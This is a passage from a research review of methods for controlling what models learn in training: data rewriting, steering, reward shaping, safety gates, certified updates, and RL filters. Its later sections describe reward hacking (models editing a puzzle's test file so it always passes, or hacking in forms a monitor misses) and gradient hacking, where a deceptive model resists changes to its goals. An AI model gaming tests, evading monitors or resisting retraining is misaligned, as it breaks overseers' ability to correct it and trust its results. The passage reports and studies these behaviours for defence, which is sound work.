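Both capability tests used only text that the classifier rated as harmless, so they can't show whether the model became worse at recognising or discussing hate speech, abilities a content moderator would need. The model could still write toxic text. When Coalson and colleagues pushed its activations opposite to a direction it had apparently learned to use to suppress toxicity, it produced toxic completions for every prompt.

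A developer can replace a whole answer instead of penalising tokens. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select 2.5% of a fine-tuning dataset, then either changed the selected examples' weights or rewrote their answers. They mainly wanted four models to admit when a question has no reliable answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer" had much larger effects, which were also larger than those of rewriting random examples.

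This is consistent with adding up the influence of each answer. If an example raises misbehaviour by 0.1, deleting it can lower misbehaviour by only 0.1. If a new answer to the same example would lower misbehaviour by 0.3, replacing the old answer gives a total drop of 0.4. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence scores with the new answers, the examples that had most discouraged abstention now encouraged it.

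There was no substantial loss of general capability in the abstention tests, and most of the improvement was on the targeted kinds of question. Capability fell more clearly when the goal was refusing harmful requests. The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B. Higher scores are better on every test, and the first two tests measure safety on harmful requests.

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
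|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete those that most discourage refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite those that most discourage refusal | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite those that most encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |

XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Luo and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the model refused too many of them. They suggest their target was too broad because it combined many kinds of harmful request. However, the XSTest score also fell to 0.252 in one run where the new answers encouraged compliance, so the score may reflect more than over-refusal.

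Rewriting an answer keeps the question but can still discard useful content. In one of the selected examples, the original answer compared two pieces of music. If the comparison was correct, replacing it with a statement that the model doesn't know would teach the model to avoid a question it could have answered. Having a model write a corrected answer would preserve more of the content, but someone would have to check the corrections.

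### Taking a trait out of the update

Preventative steering alters the model's activations during training and leaves the text unchanged. Suppose the training answers lie 5 units further along the "evil" persona vector than the model's own answers. Ordinary training would tend to close that gap by making the model more evil. If the developer adds 5 units of the vector to the activations during training, the model can fit the same answers without changing much in that direction. The developer stops adding the vector after training, and the model should then keep the facts and skills it learned from the answers but not the trait.

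Anthropic tested this on datasets built to induce bad traits. The models kept behaving well, with "little-to-no degradation" on the MMLU knowledge test. Subtracting the vector after ordinary training also reduced the traits but made the models less capable, possibly because the subtraction affects every answer, including those where the trait plays no part.

MMLU would not detect every loss of capability. For example, if a dataset contains both cruel advice and dialogue for fictional villains, steering could keep the model from learning either.

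Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested related methods on Dolci, the collection of preference pairs that had made models more willing to comply with some harmful requests. Preference training can be described with a reward r, which is higher for answers the model should learn to favour. Their method of reward shaping subtracts the part of the reward that comes from an unwanted trait:

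new reward = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, based on the model's activations, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the accepted answer has a reward of 4 and the rejected answer, a refusal, has a reward of 1. The accepted answer is clearer but complies with a harmful request, so its s is 2, while the refusal's is 0. With λ = 1, the rewards become 2 and 1, so the model can still learn to write clearly. With λ = 2, they become 0 and 1, and training favours the refusal.

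Dropping the pair would remove both lessons, and it could not raise refusals above the level the model would have reached without the pair. Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the accuracy that preference training had added on a broad set of benchmarks.

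Steering worked less well. Bhalla and colleagues first tried to strengthen refusal by steering the model on the accepted answers, but this weakened the effect of the refusal direction. They got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, to account for the refusals that the data was teaching the model to avoid. They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, but this did not consistently improve refusals.

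Reward shaping assumes that the reward is a sum of statistically independent parts, one for each trait. Bhalla and colleagues tested what happens when the parts aren't independent. They tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text or emoji. Most methods also reduced the other kinds, because the direction they found represented decorated text in general. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many narrower features, caused fewer side effects but reduced the targeted formatting less.

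Narrow faults were harder to remove. Preference training had made the model more flattering towards users with speculative physics theories, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at recognising benchmark questions, and more likely to invent links to resources on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the fan-fiction examples did not fully prevent the model from writing questionable fan fiction. The model had seen many more such examples earlier in training, and other preference pairs may have strengthened what it had already learned.

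Increasing λ reduced general sycophancy only to about its level before preference training. Further increases left sycophancy about the same but lowered benchmark accuracy. The preference data contained little flattery outside the physics examples, so a stronger correction had almost nothing left to remove and only damaged other things the model had learned.

### Requiring safety and capability to pass together

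Whatever method a developer uses, the forecast of its cost can be wrong. A two-sided gate deals with this by measuring the trained model and accepting it only if safety has improved and capability has not fallen too far. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, used one in an automated search for safety training. In each round, their system collects attacks that succeed against the current model, trains candidate models on them in several ways, and accepts a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

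- Attacks succeed less often than they do against the current model.
- The share of harmless requests it fully answers is at most 3 percentage points below the original model's share.
- Its accuracy at following instructions is at most 3 points below the original model's.

Comparing capability with the original model's rather than the previous round's prevents small losses from adding up. If several candidates pass, the system takes the one with the largest safety gain. If none passes, the search stops.

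The table shows percentage scores before and after the search. In each attack, the attacker adapts to the model's answers over a conversation of several turns. None of the training data came from this type of attack.

| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Instruction following | Reasoning (GPQA) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 94.5 → 93.2 | 83.8 → 86.9 | 85.7 → 84.9 |
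| Ministral-3-14B | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 | 86.5 → 84.8 | 71.2 → 66.2 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 95.8 → 93.7 | 87.4 → 88.4 | 87.2 → 86.3 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 90.1 → 88.3 | 72.2 → 73.7 | 77.1 → 79.4 |

The search made every model much harder to attack, with a modest loss of capability. Ministral lost the most, falling 5 points in reasoning and 3.3 in knowledge, neither of which the gate checked. Two other safety-training methods caused similar losses in this model, so the search was not unusually damaging. But a gate protects only the skills it tests and those closely related to them.

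A tolerance also allows the search to choose candidates that reduce capability, as long as the loss stays within the limit. Instruction following fell in all four models, by 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the gate did not favor candidates that lost less.

The gate's measurements were noisy because it checked compliance on only 50 harmless requests, so each refusal changed the score by 2 points. For a model that would answer 96% of such requests in the long run, the score has a standard error of 2.8 points, almost as large as the tolerance. The more candidates a system tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. The 50 requests also overlapped with the final test, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the compliance scores in the table may be slightly too favourable.

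A developer could use the same kind of gate to set a data filter's threshold, by retraining the model at several thresholds and choosing the safest version that keeps its capabilities. This would reveal capability losses that the filter's scores did not predict, but it would require a separate training run for each threshold.

### Limiting where an update can go

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look, before the new training starts, for a region of parameter settings around the current model in which every setting is guaranteed to meet a chosen standard, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update takes the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee then holds for whatever data the developer trains on.

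Their regions are boxes, which give each parameter its own lower and upper limit. Suppose a box for the two-parameter example lets the first parameter rise by at most 0.05, to limit misbehaviour. Training on C would raise that parameter by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.2. Moving the parameters back to the edge of the box halves the rise in misbehaviour but keeps the whole capability gain. However, if the method can certify only a smaller box, in which the second parameter can fall by at most 0.05, three quarters of the capability gain is lost.

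To check a box, they pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 1 and 2 and its input is 3, the product lies between 3 and 6. Doing this through every layer gives limits on the model's outputs, and therefore a worst-case accuracy for the whole box. They make the box as large as they can while keeping that accuracy acceptable.

The result also has to hold beyond the examples used to check it. For a score between 0 and 1 and a sample of N examples, they leave a safety margin of

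√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case error on the sample must therefore be no more than 6.1%.

The largest box may leave room only for changes that don't help with the new task. In a test on handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used some examples from that task to decide which parameters to leave free. A developer who knows what the new data should teach can therefore choose a box that lets the model learn more of it.

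Their language experiments updated only a single linear layer on top of a frozen model. In one, they trained a hate-speech classifier on one dataset, updated it on five others, and could still guarantee a useful minimum accuracy on the first. Applying the method to all of a language model's parameters would be much harder. The ranges widen with each layer, so the limits on the outputs become too loose to be useful unless the early layers can barely change.

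## Filtering data that the learner produces itself

In reinforcement learning, a developer can't score a pool of training data in advance, because the model writes the data as it trains. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts and a reward function scores the answers. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is called the answer's advantage. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

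Dropping an answer changes the parameters, as in any training, and so also changes the answers the model writes later. Influence scores also go out of date as the parameters change, so a developer has to keep recomputing them.

### Influence within one round

The training data is fixed within a single round, so Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, estimate influence one round at a time. They use TracIn's dot product of gradients, but the target can't be the loss on fixed test questions, because the situations an agent meets depend on how it acts. They build the target from the round's own records, each of which contains a situation, an action and its advantage:

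target = average of (log-probability of the action) × (advantage of the action)

The target rises as the model becomes more likely to repeat its better actions. The filter drops some of the records expected to lower the target. The model trains on the rest, and the improved model collects the next round of data.

On games and simulated driving and walking tasks, training with the filter matched ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds. Dropping records at random made training worse. Hu and colleagues also trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. The filter dropped about half the data and cut total running time to about a quarter. Dropping every record with a negative score often worked worse than dropping only some, probably because the effects of records don't simply add up.

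The most harmful records usually had wrong advantages. In a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, some of these records were bad moves that the algorithm had credited as good. A filter that checked only the moves would miss these errors.

The records that mattered most also changed during training. In the driving simulation, Hu and colleagues tracked which records taught the agent to slow down behind another car. At first, these were records from almost any traffic in which slowing down had worked well. Later they came mostly from similar traffic situations, and near the end of training the scores were mostly noise.

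This target would not help remove reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The target comes from the same reward, so a successful hack counts as helpful.

### Influence across rounds

A score for one round can also be wrong about the longer run. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, give examples from a game about landing a spacecraft, where records of the craft steadying itself looked harmful in their own round but improved later landings. Their method follows the shift in the parameters that a record causes, much as a metagradient does, and adds a term for the change in later data:

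extra shift at a later step = −η × average of (change in a later record's log-probability) × (that record's gradient)

If the shift raises an answer's log-probability by 0.1, that answer appears about 10% more often in later batches and so contributes about 10% more to the gradient.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues removed subsets of the data from two consecutive rounds and retrained, letting the changed model collect new data. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores for two simulated robots.

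| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Across rounds, without the change in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Across rounds, with the change in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Following the shift across rounds helped, but these correlations are still far below the 0.9 or more that MAGIC reached on fixed datasets. Including the change in later data made almost no difference. Two rounds may be too few for that effect to build up, and Liu and colleagues say it could matter more in other settings.

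They also built a filter, RINSE, which trains for up to five rounds, scores all the records, then goes back and retrains on the saved records without the worst ones. On average, it needed 42.8% less new data than ordinary training, although the extra computation made it slower overall on two of six tasks. The unfiltered model produces the saved records, so the filter affects what the model learns from those rounds without changing what it tries during them.

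### Recognising reward hacks by their gradients

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, designed a filter for hacks that are hard to spot in the text. In their main test, each prompt from the BigMath collection contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. Models learned to use the number and write plausible working around it. The filter, GRIFT, works as follows:

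1. For each answer, compute the gradient that training on it would produce, using small adapters in five of the model's layers.
2. Compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length 1.
3. Sort the gradients of all the answers into two clusters.
4. Have a strong language model read the 16 answers closest to the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.
5. Score every answer by how close it is to each centre.

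The score involves no target measure, so it isn't a counterfactual forecast. It relies on hacks and honest answers pushing the parameters in different directions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this, since it found that the main direction of the updates changed more during training in a model that learned to hack than in one that didn't.

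Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on prompts with the loophole and stopped before hacking became dominant. They had this model answer the training prompts again, kept the answers with the right final result, filtered them, and fine-tuned the model on what was left. They did the same for coding problems. An answer counts toward true accuracy only if the model still gets the problem right when the hint is wrong.

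| Training | True accuracy, BigMath | True accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Prompts with the loophole, no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Stopped early, then random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, then selection by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Stopped early, then selection by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

(This TRACE is unrelated to the data-selection method of that name. It cuts the model's reasoning short to test whether the model already has the answer.)

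The loophole lowered accuracy on BigMath by 42.7 percentage points, and the whole procedure with GRIFT recovered 31.4 of them. Stopping early accounts for 24.8 of those points, further training on randomly selected answers for 1.5, and GRIFT's selection for the other 5.1. On code, GRIFT was the only method that did better than stopping early.

The timing matters because GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of the answers were hacks. Clustering tends to produce groups of similar size, so it splits a large majority in two. Wang and colleagues filtered only once. If a model repeatedly trained on filtered answers and wrote new ones, hacks with gradients like those of honest answers might become more common.

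### Filtering once, before reinforcement learning

A developer can also filter the fine-tuning data that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target, and it writes its solution in a code file. It can also edit the file that tests the solution, so it can earn the reward by making the test always pass.

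Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat when reinforcement learning came first, but it cheated on over 96% of puzzles after fine-tuning on these solutions and then reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of puzzles correctly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

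Reducing the reward for cheating during reinforcement learning also worked, bringing the cheating rate below 20% while correct solutions kept increasing. Telling the model not to edit the tests stopped the cheating faster but did much more damage, and with the stricter wording, correct solutions fell to zero.

Of the two better methods, the filter only requires checking once which solutions in a fixed dataset are correct, while the penalty requires a detector that runs on every new answer. The detector was perfect here because cheating always changed a file in a way that a simple comparison could find.

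A clean starting dataset does not always keep a model from learning to cheat. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

### What repeated filtering selects for

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same puzzle with an imperfect monitor. It detected only answers that replaced the test with one that always passed. When they penalised those answers, Qwen3-8B stopped giving them and the monitor detected no hacks, but about 26% of the model's answers now removed the part of the test that checks that each number is used once.

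This can happen without any intention to evade the monitor. Suppose a model attempts 90% of problems honestly, hacks 9% in a way the monitor catches, and hacks 1% in a way it misses. Honest attempts pass the test 30% of the time and hacks always pass. After each round, the model learns to imitate the answers that passed, in proportion to how common they were.

| Rounds of training | No filter: honest | No filter: caught form | No filter: missed form | With filter: honest | With filter: missed form |
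|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 24% | 3% | 96% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | 2% | 88% | 10% | 18% | 82% |

(Before the first round, the other 9% in the filtered case are hacks that the monitor catches.)

The filter seems to work at first, because honesty rises after one round. But the hacks that the monitor misses still pass more often than honest attempts, so the ratio of missed hacks to honest attempts is multiplied by 3.3 each round. Without the filter, most hacks would have stayed in the form that the monitor catches.

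Ward and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model with 135 million parameters on six small tasks. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and the reward function mistakenly gave extra credit for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor caught all of these except "indeed", and a model trained with a penalty learned to write "indeed" every time. Across the six tasks, models trained with either filtering or penalties hacked almost only in ways the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties fail in this way, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice.

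### Sending the update to a removable part

Gradient routing trains on the hacks that the monitor catches but controls which parameters learn from them. Ward and colleagues add two small sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to delete after training, and leave the original parameters fixed. Both sets are active while the model writes its answers. An ordinary answer updates both, but an answer that the monitor flags updates only the set to be deleted.

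When the developer drops a flagged answer, the model learns nothing from it, so that kind of hack becomes rarer and others can take its place. With routing, the model still learns from the answer, and the hack still gets its full reward. In the example above, the model would hack about as much as it does without a filter, mostly in the form that the monitor catches. The monitor could therefore send most of what the model learns about hacking to the part that the developer later deletes.

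On the arithmetic puzzle, the model hacked in up to 38% of its answers before the deletion and almost never afterwards. On a version that could not be hacked, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When no answers had been routed, deleting one set of parameters left a hacking rate of about 22%. So that the model would still work after the deletion, Ward and colleagues had also separately trained the parameters they kept, using other coding problems.

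The method can remove hacks that the monitor missed, and Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- The model may try fewer new hacks while the one it already knows is earning the reward.
- The deleted set may already make the missed hacks likely, so they cause only small updates.
- It may also take up most of those updates, because it already contains features related to hacking.

They have little direct evidence for the last two. In some of the small tasks, the model kept using missed hacks throughout training, so the first reason can't explain everything.

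Routing often leaves the model somewhat worse at the intended task than a penalty does. Honest answers also update the set that the developer later deletes, so deleting it can remove some useful skill. And if the model comes to hack in every answer, it produces no honest answers to learn from.

Ward and colleagues also tried routing on a fixed dataset of coding tasks, where the model's behaviour can't change the data. Half of the examples were hacks, and the monitor had labelled only a fifth of those. When told to hack, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with routing did so on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on the data with every hack removed did so on about 30%. The advantage was unclear with ordinary prompts, and each result comes from a single training run.

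### Models that write their own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model influences its training data through the answers it gives. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, have the model write the data deliberately. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five sets of statements that follow from it. Each set is called a self-edit.
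2. For each set, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program keeps the set that gave the most accurate copy, and trains the original model to write more sets like it.

The program measures the result of a trial update on each set of statements, so it doesn't have to forecast what the set will teach. Fine-tuning on the sets it keeps is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept set has a reward of 1 and contributes its ordinary gradient to the update, while discarded sets have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing.

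The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on the passage plus statements from the untrained model. After two rounds of learning to write better statements, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with statements from the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to alter the examples in visual puzzles and what learning rate to use. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% on eight puzzles that Zweiger and colleagues had selected because this kind of training could solve them.

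Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five sets for each would take two to three hours if the trials ran one after another. Each round also needs new trials, because a set that helps the current model may not help a later one.

The trial measures only accuracy on questions about one passage, so a harmful side effect could go unnoticed unless the developer also used something like a two-sided gate. For example, when Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits to the same model, it gradually forgot earlier passages. Choosing data gives the model only limited control over its training, but according to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

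### Could a model protect its own aims?

A model that influences its training data might use that influence to keep its current goals. Researchers call this gradient hacking, although the original idea did not involve choosing data. Evan Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* (2019) describes a deceptive model that checks whether its goal has changed and fails badly at its task if it has. Changing the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would not change it. As a defence, Hubinger proposes inspecting the model throughout training, not only at the end.

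Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that this would almost certainly fail in ordinary training on fixed data. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, including those that carry out the check, so it weakens a check that raises the loss. The gradient also describes only the slope at the current parameters, which doesn't show whether a larger change would make the model fail suddenly. Training therefore makes the change anyway and then repairs the damage.

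Hubinger answers the first point by arguing that the check never has to fail, so training creates no pressure to remove it. But a check that doesn't affect the slope can't steer the updates either. The plan seems to need a check that affects the slope only when the goal starts to change, and nobody has shown how a model could build one. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a discussion whose contributors tried to construct an example by hand, but found neither a good one nor a proof that none exists.

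Conjecture limits its argument to fixed data and accepts that a model could steer its training when its own outputs become training data. In the table above, a behaviour that starts at 0% stays at 0%, because there is nothing to reward. A model could therefore avoid learning a behaviour by never trying it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) investigates whether language models can learn to resist reinforcement learning in this way.

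A model might also influence what it learns from its rewarded answers. In *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking* (2026), Fiora Starlight argues that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus may have strengthened its own good values in this way. The model often explained its kind motives while answering. If those answers earned high rewards, training would have reinforced the motives along with the answers. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* describes an early experiment that produced the same habit in GPT-4.1 by training it to have a particular character. This suggests where the habit might come from, but it isn't evidence that the habit changed what Claude learned. Testing that would require the records of Claude's training, or a new training run with the explanations removed from the rewarded answers.

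Steering through outputs seems easier than manipulating gradients directly, because a model can plan its answers in words without knowing its own parameters. It would still have to predict what those answers will teach it, and current models forecast the effects of their own training poorly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers direct manipulation highly unlikely to succeed until models can reason at length within their activations, without writing anything down. It proposes testing for simpler abilities that gradient hacking would require, such as resisting fine-tuning when told to. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith suggests testing more directly by giving a model access to its own parameters, or another model's, and asking it to change them so that later training has a chosen result.
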